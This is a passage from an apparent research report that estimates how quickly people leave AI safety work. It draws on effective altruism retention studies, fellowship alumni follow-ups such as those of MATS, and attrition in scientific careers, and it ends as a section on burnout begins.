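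The signs in the equations are also inconsistent. Both decay rates are negative numbers, but the research equation adds its decay term while the influence equation subtracts its own. As written, the influence equation makes influence grow by 25% a year with no spending. The stated half-life shows that Cook and Corlouer meant it to shrink.

Modeling people separately from knowledge could change the estimated stock considerably. Suppose half of each year's addition is people, who leave at 15% a year, and half is knowledge, which decays at 3%. A single year's addition would then have a half-life of 9.4 years instead of 23. If the funder added the same amount every year from 2022 to 2040, the stock from those additions would be 28% smaller in 2040 than at a uniform 3%. Cook and Corlouer's 90% confidence interval for the decay of research, 1% to 20% a year, is wide enough to include heavy attrition.

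The effect of faster decay on the best spending plan is harder to work out. The sensitivity tests vary the discount rate, the growth of funds and several other inputs separately, but not the decay of research. Decay makes early spending less useful if AGI comes late, which is a reason to save, but it can also favour spending quickly. In one case, where influence decays fast and research is a poor substitute for it, the funder should spend heavily at once even though AGI is as likely to arrive after 2050 as before. This early spending is a bet that AGI will come much sooner, while the influence lasts. Early recruitment would be a similar bet in a field that people leave quickly.

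An alternate model in the same post comes closer to treating labour directly. It has a stock of capacity, made up of skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Capacity shrinks only when the community uses it up in intense direct work, which Cook and Corlouer call "crunching", so the model includes no other departures. At 20% a year, unused capacity grows 7.4-fold in a decade. If departures cut that rate to 10%, it would grow only 2.7-fold.

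In this model, the best plan uses up at most about 3% of capacity a year in the near term if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. The heaviest crunching comes after the most likely date for AGI, because for a while capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. If attrition slowed this growth, the crunch would come earlier. The results of crunching also become less useful over time. According to the post, 37% of the work is still useful after one year, but the post's continuous decay rate of 50% a year leaves 61%.

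Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, describes training and hiring as ways to build capacity. Correcting a mistaken belief about when AGI will arrive brings larger gains in the capacity model than in the main one. Cook attributes this partly to higher returns to saving, which attrition would reduce. Cook also notes that crunch-like work may build skills, so the model may separate using capacity from building it too sharply. Crunching is the closest thing to burnout in any of the four models, but it happens only when the planner chooses it.

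### Newer work on labour and compute

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord uses this uncertainty to defend work that takes several years to produce results, such as founding research fields and training students in AI safety. The case for compounding is weaker over the 12 years to that median than over 30 years. At 15.4% growth a year, if nobody leaves, one hour becomes about six in 12 years and a hundred in 30.

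The possibility of a long wait makes early recruitment more valuable, but much less so when attrition is high. Leaving aside training and retirement, a recruit at 5% annual attrition does 9.0 years of work over a 12-year horizon and 19.9 over a 100-year one. At 15%, the figures are 5.6 and 6.7. The longer horizon therefore adds 120% to the recruit's work at 5% attrition but only 20% at 15%, unless recruits go on to recruit more people.

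Evidence that such work succeeds is often a count of the people who joined. Ord mentions that since its launch in 2009, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact, which has only a small staff, with introducing thousands of people to AI safety and helping them look for work in it. Neither number measures how many of these people are still involved.

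Retention also matters for plans that focus on AI arriving early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that direct work on these scenarios builds a research community that could move to other problems if AI takes longer. After ten extra years at 15% attrition, only 22% of that community would still be in the field.

Two models from October 2026 are about when to use computing power (compute) for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator chooses how an AI company divides its compute among making models more powerful, making them safer and serving customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also treats safety research as a use of compute. Both cover the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything.

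In a scenario from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety research gets 5% of compute, and that amount doubles in six months. A human team with 15% annual attrition and no hiring would shrink by 7% over that time. Such losses matter little in a short takeoff, but earlier departures affect how many experienced researchers are available when it begins. Of the people who joined four years before the takeoff, 82% would still be in the field at 5% annual attrition and 55% at 15%.

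## How long people stay in the effective altruism community

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how their money or careers can do the most good, and act on the answer. Its members have been counting how many people leave since at least 2014. Many early AI safety workers came to the field through the movement, so these counts could substitute for records of the field itself. For example, the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) included Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, who later became a grantmaker for work on global catastrophic risks.

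The movement also works on global poverty, animal welfare and other problems. About 1,850 people took its 2024 survey, which asked how they rank these causes (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Someone who gives up AI safety for poverty work has left the field but not the movement, and retention studies usually count that person as still involved. Others stay in the field but distance themselves from the movement. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found that 31% of the 398 members surveyed had stopped referring to effective altruism but still promoted its projects or ideas.

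A donor can also stay involved for decades without the employer or grant that a researcher needs. People who worked full time in the movement are therefore the closest match to AI safety researchers, but the samples of them are small.

### People the researchers knew

In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie traced 38 people met about five years earlier, during Savoie's first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a job or pledging to donate. Sixteen put effective altruism first in most major decisions, which Savoie treated as equivalent to donating half of their income. For the other 22, it was one factor among several, which Savoie treated as equivalent to donating 10%.

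Of the 16 people who started at the higher level, 7 were no longer there after five years, as were 14 of the 22 who started at the lower level. Nobody had moved up. Savoie later explained that about three quarters of those who fell from the higher level had moved to the lower one rather than leaving. Benjamin Todd, who then ran the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred from this that only about two of the 16 had left altogether. The yearly dropout rate for the 16 is 11.5% if every fall counts and 2.7% if only complete departures do.

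Savoie could include only people who had stayed in touch, and worried that the true losses were larger because friendships with people who leave tend to fade. Many of those who drifted had started a first job, moved to a new city, married or had children. One commenter, a new parent, said colleagues had wrongly assumed that parenthood had ended the commenter's interest in the work. The commenter thought such assumptions could become self-fulfilling, because people in the movement often share opportunities informally.

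Another commenter listed the 17 members of CEA's 2011 team and estimated that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. The other quarter appears to be the four people about whom the commenter could find no current information. One of those four later returned to work at CEA, while another team member, listed in a senior role in the movement, soon stopped identifying with it. In a group of 17, each such correction changes the dropout rate by about six percentage points. In 2020, nine years on, Todd counted three people who had left and two more who had become less involved. The term "early staff" overstates their role, since a former member of the team recalled that in 2011 they were all students and volunteers, some giving only about five hours a week for a year. Todd's team found a similar dropout rate, about 14% over six years, among the early staff of another organisation.

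Todd's colleagues also went through the 69 names on the attendance list of a retreat that CEA held in 2014, relying first on memory and then on 80,000 Hours' data for unclear cases. They counted people as still involved if they were doing at least the equivalent of keeping a pledge to donate 10% of their income. By that standard, about 10 had left after six years. One of the 24 speakers had left, compared with 20% of everyone else. None of the 14 people listed as staff had clearly left, though two had become less involved.

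This is a better sample than Savoie's because the list dates from 2014, so nobody could have chosen the names knowing who would later leave. But it is still too small to show that experienced people hardly ever leave. If the 24 speakers are a random sample of people like them, one departure is compatible with a true six-year dropout rate of up to about 21%.

The last of these groups was 27 people whose career changes 80,000 Hours regarded as its greatest successes. None had left after an average of about two years. That is about 54 person-years, too few to rule out an attrition rate of 5% a year. Todd acknowledged that people may be unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs.

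### What surveys and donation records add

Surveys reach more people but make it harder to tell who has left. About 1,500 people answered the movement's survey in 2014, and 885 respondents to the 2018 survey said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. From comparisons like this, *EA Survey 2018* (Wildeford, 2019) estimates that retention is about 60% after four to five years. Members who joined by 2014 but answered only the later survey inflate the estimate, while members who stayed but skipped the later survey lower it.

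Wildeford also matched email addresses across surveys. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% appeared under the same one in 2017 and 15% in 2018. The article's conclusion describes the 16% as retention after four to five years, but it covers two. The share barely fell in the third year, which suggests that most of the missing people had changed address or lost interest in surveys. If people leaving the community had caused the first drop, the share should have kept falling at roughly the same pace.

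In *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021), Ben West of CEA measured this kind of error directly. West checked how many people who used CEA's services in 2020 had used them again by mid-2021, for instance by attending an event or reading the online forum. The records showed that 56% of the 1,091 people at a 2020 online conference had done so, as had 70% of the 129 attendees who worked for an organisation in the movement. West then looked up the other 39 employees individually. Most had kept their jobs or found similar ones, or West knew they were still involved. Only six had left, so their one-year retention was about 95%.

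So among people with jobs in the movement, disappearing from the records was more than six times as common as leaving. The check also shares a weakness with Todd's, since West relied on personal knowledge for eight of the 39. Given sampling error alone, the true attrition rate could be from about 2% to 10% a year, or a dropout rate of about 10% to 40% over five years.

West calculated that detecting a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90% would require a sample of 185 people. That sample is large enough only if the 95% is known exactly, and comparing two separate yearly samples would take about 430 people in each. Attrition could therefore double among the movement's employees without a study of this size revealing it. Because of this difficulty, CEA considered tracking the use of its services instead.

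Giving What We Can has the longest records, but they cover donations. In 2014 it found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped replying. It estimated that 5.8% stopped giving each year. At that rate, about 74% would still be giving after five years. Wildeford thought this too optimistic, and newer data support that view. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of people who pledge 10% of their income for life record a donation five years later.

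Giving What We Can also published the underlying figures for each year's new pledgers. Of the 3,642 people who pledged between 2013 and 2018, 50% recorded a donation in their first year, 37% in the next and 28% five years after the first. The number who recorded a donation fell by 27% in one year and then by about 7% a year. Counting formal resignations would have missed almost all of this decline, since only 103 of more than 8,000 lifetime pledges ended in 2023 and 2024.

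Some pledgers give without recording it, as several said in comments on Jeff Kaufman's *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023). Kaufman also learned that many new pledgers now make their first donation through Giving What We Can's website, which records it automatically. This raises the first-year figure and makes the later fall look steeper. But Whitfield's surveys of people with no recorded donations found little sign that most of them were giving. The evaluation estimates that pledgers give 14% more than they record. If all of this extra giving came from pledgers with no recorded donations who gave typical amounts, the share still giving after five years would rise from 28% to only about 32%.

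Whitfield assumed that the share of pledgers recording donations would level off at 28% and stay there until retirement. In the latest figures, every group that pledged between 2014 and 2018 had fallen below that level, to between 23% and 27%, although late reports may raise these numbers slightly. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concludes that attrition is faster than the organisation had estimated, and that those who stay give more over time.

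The table converts all these results into yearly rates.

| Group | People | Years | Outcome | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances, higher commitment | 16 | 5 | 44% below starting level | 12% |
| Acquaintances, lower commitment | 22 | 5 | 64% below starting level | 20% |
| CEA's 2011 team | 17 | 9 | 18% left | 2.2% |
| Speakers at the 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% left | 0.7% |
| Other guests at the retreat | 45 | 6 | 20% left | 3.7% |
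| 80,000 Hours' top career changes | 27 | About 2 | None left | 0% |
| Employees in the movement, 2020 | 129 | About 1 | 5% left | 4.8% |
| Donation pledgers, 2014 estimate | All members | 1 | 5.8% stopped giving | 6.0% |
| Respondents to the 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 | About 40% missing | 13% |
| People who pledged in 2013–2018 | 3,642 | 5 | 44% fewer recorded donations | 12% |

Studies that looked for complete departures among named individuals found rates below 5%. Those that count reduced commitment or missing records as leaving mostly found 12% or more. Part of this gap is real, because speakers and employees are more committed than the average survey respondent, but much of it comes from how the studies define leaving. For AI safety researchers, 1% to 5% a year is the better starting point, though it relies heavily on people judging their colleagues.

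### Todd's estimates

In 2020 Todd combined most of the earlier samples into estimates for four levels of involvement. The estimates are rough personal judgements and assume that the movement continues in something like its 2020 form. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, and others quote them as dropout rates, although Todd said he focused mainly on people becoming less involved. If so, fewer people would leave completely than those rates suggest.

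Todd expected the dropout rate in years five to ten to be 50 to 75% of the rate in the first five years. The last column of the table uses that assumption.

| Group | Dropout over five years | Yearly rate | Still involved after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with close social ties to the movement (about 500 people) | 10% | 2.1% | 83–86% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% | 4.5% | 68–72% |
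| Enthusiasts without close social ties | 30% | 7.1% | 54–60% |
| People with a donation pledge but little other involvement | 40% | 10.2% | 42–48% |

Social ties are prominent in this scheme because Todd thought that having friends and colleagues in the movement predicted retention better than declared dedication did. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the samples separates social ties from dedication. Savoie grouped people by dedication and found high losses, while the speakers and staff at the retreat had both dedication and colleagues. The estimate for the most engaged group also depends on very few people, since Todd gave most weight to the 24 speakers.

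West's annual retention figure of 95% is almost identical to the 95.6% implied by Todd's estimate for the 2,000 most engaged people. The agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because West's sample is compatible with every dropout rate in the table.

Todd gave an example in which 10% of the most engaged people drop out in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following 20. Multiplying the three retention rates gives a 71% chance of staying for 30 years. Over a 40-year career, the expected involvement is about 30 years. Todd had previously assumed that a typical member would stay for less than half a career, but now concluded that much of the impact of the most engaged would come from work done more than 15 years in the future.

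This conclusion goes far beyond the data. Todd's longest sample covers nine years, and about three quarters of those 30 years come later. Most members were under 35 in 2020, so few had reached the ages at which mortgages, children and retirement savings might lead them to leave. Todd had seen little sign of parents leaving but was unsure whether that would last. The median age of survey respondents rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, so the question should become easier to answer.

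Over shorter periods, the estimates are better grounded and the differences between groups matter less. At the yearly rates in the table, a recruit who needed no training would do about 9.0 years of work in ten years in the most engaged group and 6.3 in the least engaged.

### Churches, civil rights activists and vegetarians

West spent a day looking for other movements to compare with Todd's figures, and was not very happy with any of the results. West first used a study of people who had attended youth groups at large Southern Baptist churches in the United States. Of those most engaged as teenagers, 42% no longer reported high involvement. After adjusting for the respondents' ages, West estimated a five-year dropout rate of 54%, compared with Todd's 20% for the 2,000 most engaged effective altruists.

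One commenter objected that Todd had counted people as involved even if they did little more than donate. The equivalent measure for the churches would be the 8% who no longer reported even moderate involvement (roughly monthly attendance). With West's adjustment for age, that gives a five-year dropout rate of about 10%, the same as Todd's figure for the core of the movement. West replied that the study had recruited people through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, which would miss many who had left. Depending on how involvement is defined, the churches keep people either much less well than effective altruism or about as well.

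West estimated dropout among political activists from a follow-up of people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. About 20 years later, 48% of participants and 33% of those who had applied but withdrawn were active in some social movement. At a constant rate, this implies five-year dropout of 17% for participants and 24% for those who withdrew. (West's table gives 15% for participants.) These figures are the most comparable to Todd's, since effective altruists can also change causes without counting as dropouts.

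West's full range for the activists, 15 to 51%, is much wider because it includes weaker measures. The 51% comes from the share of withdrawn applicants who were very involved in the antinuclear movement two decades later. Most of them had presumably never joined that movement, so their absence from it is little evidence of dropout. Another measure found that 90% of participants were active in civil rights at some time in the five years after the campaign. West treated this as retention after one year and got a five-year dropout rate of 41%. Treating it as retention over the whole five years would give 10%.

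The comparison with vegetarians contains an error that changes its conclusion. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, estimated that people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average. In the summary, West presents the annual dropout rate this implies, 14 to 26%, as the five-year rate, and concludes that effective altruism retains people about as well or slightly worse. West confirmed the error when a commenter questioned the figure, and corrected the main text to 53–77% over five years, but not the summary. If departures are spread continuously through the year, the range is about 50 to 72%. Either way, vegetarians drop out faster than even the least engaged of Todd's four groups.

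However, these figures assume a constant dropout rate, and another commenter thought that half of all vegetarians might give up much sooner than the average suggests. The comparisons make Todd's estimates look plausible for a voluntary movement, but are too rough to make them more precise.

### Since the collapse of FTX

Todd warned in 2020 that past data might understate departures because the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known supporters and largest funders, so the movement lost both jobs and trust.

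Moss and colleagues ran their survey about a year later, in December 2023 and January 2024. Of the respondents, 39% said they were less engaged than a year earlier and 29% said they were more engaged. Only 4.3% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating to them. Average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, slightly below the 7.0 measured soon after the collapse. Moss and colleagues recruited most respondents by emailing people who had answered an earlier survey and agreed to further contact, so the 4.3% is probably well below the true share. They noted that the survey probably also undercounted people who had sharply reduced their involvement.

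In the 2024 survey, about 86% of members thought they were likely to be involved in three years' time, and 5% thought it unlikely. These were the intentions of people who had already stayed through the crisis. Savoie found that most of the people who drifted away had once been very confident that they would remain altruistic.

Giving What We Can's figures don't depend on who answers a survey, and they show only a small change. Of the people who pledged in 2021, 71% recorded a donation in their first year and 52% in their second. Of those who pledged in 2022, whose second year began after the collapse, 63% and 43% did. In both groups, the number of people who recorded a donation in their second year was about 70% of the number in their first, as it had been for people who pledged from 2018 to 2020.

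Established donors may have begun to leave slightly faster. Among people who pledged between 2014 and 2018, the number recording a donation fell by 4.5% from the pledge years that began in 2020 to those that began in 2021. It then fell by 6.7% and 6.8% in the next two years, although one would normally expect losses to slow as a group ages. The timing only loosely matches FTX's collapse in November 2022, since part of the 6.7% fall came earlier, and late reporting could account for some of the 6.8% fall.

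Recruitment changed far more. New lifetime pledges fell from 1,520 in 2022 to 584 in 2023, then rose to 790 in 2024. Whitfield attributes the slowdown partly to slower growth in the wider movement and partly to Giving What We Can not prioritising new pledges until early 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism likewise reported moderate falls in engagement with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20 to 25% in a year. Like headcounts, these totals do not show how many earlier participants came back.

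When a funder collapses, employees may lose their jobs even though donors can keep giving, so the pledge data could miss the losses that matter most for a research field. Nobody appears to have repeated West's check of individual employees since 2021.

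## How long people stay in AI safety work after training

The alumni lists of AI safety fellowships show who took part and when, so they are the closest thing the field has to the records needed to study attrition. In the follow-ups published so far, about four fifths of alumni were in AI safety, usually two years or less after their training. Most of these follow-ups rely on LinkedIn profiles or voluntary surveys, and several are programmes' studies of their own alumni.

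### Alumni of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines 647 profiles of past and current participants in nine fellowships. Of these, 218 are from MATS, which trains researchers in Berkeley and London, and 118 are from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance. Clay chose "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job.

About 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profit organisations. Clay called this result directional because it came from a quick exercise. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay then judged whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Two commenters were surprised that the share was so high. In a group this large, random sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way, but the definition could change the result much more. If one in eight of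 the people Clay counted had a borderline job, excluding them would lower the share to 70%.

Including current participants may also have raised the figure. If they made up a tenth of the profiles and Clay counted them all as working in the field, the share among people who had finished was 78%.

Clay found that 139 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, including 13 who did both. Among fellowships with more than 30 LinkedIn profiles, the share of fellows who went on to another ranged from 6.9% for MATS to 20.2% for ERA. These figures are probably too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

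Clay thought so much repetition late in training looked inefficient. A commenter replied that some people may need six months to change careers instead of three. On that view little time is lost, since three extra months are only 2.5% of a ten-year horizon. Second fellowships are a bigger problem for retention estimates, because someone on one counts as still in the field but may not yet have found a job there.

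### What MATS reports about its alumni

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (limiting the harm they can do if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% of respondents were working in the field.

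One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Two other alumni working on capabilities replied after MATS had closed the dataset. Including them would raise the share to 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because several other people had also replied late. Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, though some of them may not work on capabilities. MATS's longitudinal career data suggest a higher figure, with about one alumnus in a capabilities job for every eight in safety jobs. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that would be 10% of all alumni.

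In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security. A 2026 MATS call for applications gave the same figure for the same group. MATS may have reused the old number or counted again. If it counted again, either very few alumni had left the field since the first count or returning alumni had replaced those who left.

An earlier 2026 version of MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gave the share of all alumni still in the field as 80% and the number of participants as 527. The newer version, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 75% and 631. It is more likely that the earlier page reused the figure for people who had graduated before 2025, or that MATS changed how it counted, than that a wave of alumni left. If 80% of the first 527 were still in the field, only half of the 104 newcomers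 could have been. If all the newcomers were in the field, the share among the first 527 must have dropped to 70% within months.

MATS also still supports many of its recent alumni. After the 12-week fellowship, it offers another 6 to 12 months of funded research and accepts over 80% of fellows into this extension. These fellows are doing AI safety work, but that is weak evidence of whether they will find a post when the funding ends. A good test of retention therefore has to come more than a year after the main programme.

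### In the field but without a stable job

In 2024, 50 people applied for a four-month MATS extension; 36 got places and none dropped out. Five months after it ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed. MATS counted any paid position in a company, university or other programme as employment. With only 18 people, the true unemployment rate among similar fellows could be from about 6% to 39%.

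Few of the 15 who were still in the field had a conventional job. Six were independent researchers and four were PhD students. It is unclear whether one or three worked at established organisations, because the summary gives 6% and a later passage gives about 17%. Most had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, although one person took a technical role outside safety at such a company.

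Independent research was almost as common in the 2024 survey, where it accounted for 37% of the people still in the field. Some alumni choose it, but others do it while they look for a position. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful. Insecure contracts may lead to departures that happen too late for a follow-up after a year or two to detect. West found 95% annual retention in the effective altruism movement, but this is not a fair comparison because everyone in that sample started with a job.

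### What 80% implies about yearly attrition

To calculate a yearly departure rate from the share of alumni still in the field, one must know how long ago they trained. The table is based on a constant departure rate.

| Average time since training | Attrition rate if 80% remain | Attrition rate if 75% remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 29% |
| 2 years | 11% | 14% |
| 3 years | 7% | 10% |
| 4 years | 6% | 7% |

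For MATS alumni, the evidence supports an average of about two years since graduation. The programme's 2024 response rate implies that its first four programmes had about 157 alumni, and the total had reached about 450 by 2025. If the next four cohorts were of similar size, people who graduated before 2025 had finished, on average, slightly less than two years before the 2025 announcement. The average could not have been four years, because MATS had existed for only about three and a half. If 80% stayed over those two years, about 12 or 13% left each year.

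By late 2026 the average had hardly changed, because the programme kept growing. MATS counted 446 fellows in its call for summer 2026, so nearly a third of the 631 participants came after that count. The newer figure of 75% implies attrition of about 14 to 18% a year, depending on whether it includes the latest cohort.

Clay didn't publish the dates of the nine fellowships' cohorts, and left retention after one, two and three years for future work. The average time since the fellowship is unlikely to be much above two years, since the profiles include current participants and a third come from MATS. For 6% of people to leave each year, that average would have to be four years, so neither dataset supports a 6% rate if the rate is constant.

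Departures are probably not constant, however. Some people counted as outside AI safety finished a fellowship and never found work in the field. Suppose that 15% of fellows fail to make this transition and the rest leave at 3% a year. After two years, 80% of the original group are in AI safety, the same as with a constant rate of 11%, but the two cases have very different consequences for early recruitment:

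| Pattern of departures | In the field after 2 years | Expected working years over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% leave each year | 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 15% never start, then 3% leave each year | 80% | 7.3 | 12.8 |

Some evidence supports the second pattern. Three of the 18 extension fellows were unemployed, which fits an early loss of roughly this size. MATS's results also changed little as the time since training increased. The alumni who answered in 2024 had finished a little over a year earlier, and their 78% retention implies attrition of about 20% a year. If people had kept leaving at that rate, only about 70% of those who graduated before 2025 would have been in the field when MATS reported 80%. The comparison is weak because the groups only partly overlap and MATS had begun looking up alumni individually to fill the gaps in its survey.

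Results from shorter courses show why people entering and leaving the field need to be counted separately. Of the 342 people admitted to BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course, about 18 were already working on AI safety, and 123 were working on it roughly full time by 2024. Most of the other 219 had never joined the field, so they don't count as leavers. Some of the original 18 may also have left, which the net gain of 105 people would not show.

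AI Safety Camp, where newcomers spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor, raises the same difficulty. For their impact assessment of the camp, Holton and Yagudin received 24 survey replies, from about 10% of all participants. Seventeen people were working on AI safety or had a side project in it, one had left, and one was still hoping to start. Holton and Yagudin also traced 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. Someone who published once and then left would still be counted, so this result measures entry into the field.

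A forecast should therefore separate the first year or two from the rest of a career. A planner could assume that 15 to 20% of graduates from a selective fellowship never settle in the field, and that a few per cent of the others leave each year. The annual rate is much less certain than the early loss because it is based largely on follow-ups of people with jobs in effective altruism.

### People missing from the data

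All these estimates leave out a large share of alumni. Clay's 218 MATS profiles, for instance, cover about half of the 446 fellows that MATS counted for its summer 2026 call. The next table shows how much the missing people could change each result, assuming Clay's coverage of the other fellowships was similar.

| Follow-up | Alumni covered | In AI safety, of those covered | If none of the missing are | If half are | If all are |
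|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fellowships | About 50% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 63% | 90% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 50% | 83% | 42% | 67% | 92% |
| AI Safety Camp survey | About 10% | 71% | 7% | 52% | 97% |

It is unrealistic to assume that all or none of the people missing from Clay's dataset were in AI safety. If half were, overall retention would be 65% after two years, which implies a constant attrition rate of 22%.

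These results probably overstate how many people stay, but it is hard to tell by how much. Someone who has returned to an ordinary software job has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, or to answer the organisers' questions, than someone who is using it to build a career in the field. Most of the missing employees whom West looked up had not left, and if missing fellowship alumni were as likely to have stayed as those employees, the results would barely change. But the alumni are probably less likely to have stayed, because many have not yet found jobs in the field.

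Only 123 alumni, about a quarter of the total, replied to a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025. MATS warned that they were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The survey's published breakdown by cohort isn't reliable enough to show whether older cohorts were leaving. Its table puts 83 to 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50 to 80% or more. The table also puts at least half of every cohort at a leading AI company, so either its categories overlap heavily or something went wrong in the coding. Each cohort also had only four to 20 respondents, too few to reveal a gradual decline.

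Programmes that assess themselves also have a stake in the results. MATS uses its retention figure to attract applicants. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin's assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and organisers could comment before publication. Holton and Yagudin disclosed all of this in the report, and searched for participants' publications partly to correct for bias in the survey.

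Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, agrees that a capable independent team would be preferable to internal evaluation, but says such a team would need serious expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire. That expertise matters more for judging the value of research than for measuring retention, which mainly requires a complete list of alumni, a clear definition of AI safety work and the time to look everyone up.

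MATS has begun to address the gap by advertising for an analyst. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will collect career data on a fixed schedule, consolidate the historical records and have informed evaluators check random samples. If the data include dates, they could show whether attrition falls after the first year.

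Even perfect records would cover only an unusually selective programme. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. If a much larger programme accepted people with less research experience, more of them would probably fail to find safety jobs. A funder estimating the value of recruiting another thousand people should therefore expect lower retention than MATS reports, unless the number of jobs also grows.

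### Scientific careers as a baseline

Studies of scientists cover far more people over much longer periods. Most of these studies, including the one by Boothby and colleagues, count scientists as having left when they stop publishing, because no international database follows researchers from job to job.

*Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) covers astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. Half of the scientists who started in the 1960s had stopped publishing after 35 years, compared with five years for those who started in the 2010s. The number of people earning PhDs had grown faster than the number of academic posts. Over the same period, the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, never leading a publication, rose from 25% to 60%.

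The data covered 71,164 astronomers, 20,704 ecologists and 17,646 roboticists, but could not show where people went when they stopped publishing. In Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*, Walsh suggested they may have gone into teaching, research administration or industrial research. The five-year figure is also based on a short follow-up, since the paper appeared in 2018. A scientist who started in 2010 and took a long break from publishing could be counted as having left.

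*Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) offers a better baseline for recent careers. It followed 142,776 scientists in 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000, and 232,843 who first published in 2010. It used data up to 2022 and counted scientists as having left only if they last published in 2018 or earlier. About a third of the 2000 cohort had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, which is equivalent to losing 8% of those remaining each year for the first five years and 6% for the next five.

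| Group | Half had stopped publishing after | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields, starting in the 1960s | 35 years | 2% |
| Three fields, starting in the 2010s | 5 years | 14% |
| Scientists in 38 countries, starting in 2000 | About 10 years | 7% |
| Biomedical PhDs, most interdisciplinary 1% | About 8 years | 9% |
| Biomedical PhDs, moderately interdisciplinary | More than 20 years | Below 3.5% |

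The biomedical figures come from a study of 154,021 people with PhDs. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists its abstract alongside Milojević and colleagues' paper. The study excludes anyone who dropped out of graduate school, which may be one reason why moderately interdisciplinary researchers lasted so much longer than the scientists in the broader samples. This suggests that AI safety fellows who have already spent several years in research may stay longer than those trying it for the first time.

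At the 8% rate for the first five years, about 85% of scientists would still be publishing after two years. The 75 to 80% found among fellowship alumni is somewhat lower, but the definitions differ. Scientists who move to a company and stop publishing count as leavers, whereas alumni who join a company's safety team don't, which makes retention among scientists look lower by comparison. Kwiek and Szymula, like Boothby and colleagues, also left out anyone with only one paper, which makes it look higher. The fellowship figures have no such filter, and they include some people who had never had a research job.

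Early success may not help much to predict who will stay. Milojević and colleagues found that scientists who published more at first tended to have longer careers, but neither early productivity nor citations reliably predicted how long an individual's career would last. A fellowship that selects applicants for their research record may therefore improve the quality of its research more than its retention.

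Attrition also varies too much across scientific careers to give a single rate for AI safety. Among women who began publishing in medicine in 2000, Kwiek and Szymula found that 42% in Germany were still publishing after ten years, compared with 72% in Portugal. Those figures correspond to attrition rates of 8.7% and 3.3% a year. Part of the gap could come from young doctors who publish during their training and then treat patients full time. AI safety has no comparable ten-year record, and the first MATS cohort will not reach ten years until 2032.

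## How common burnout is and how it reduces work

The follow-ups of fellowship alumni give a rough idea of how many people leave AI safety, but not much about why. Burnout is one possible reason. It also reduces the output of people who stay, which retention figures don't measure. In the most relevant survey, more than half of respondents had some experience of burnout, but the survey was small and people use the word to mean very different things.

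### How researchers define and count burnout

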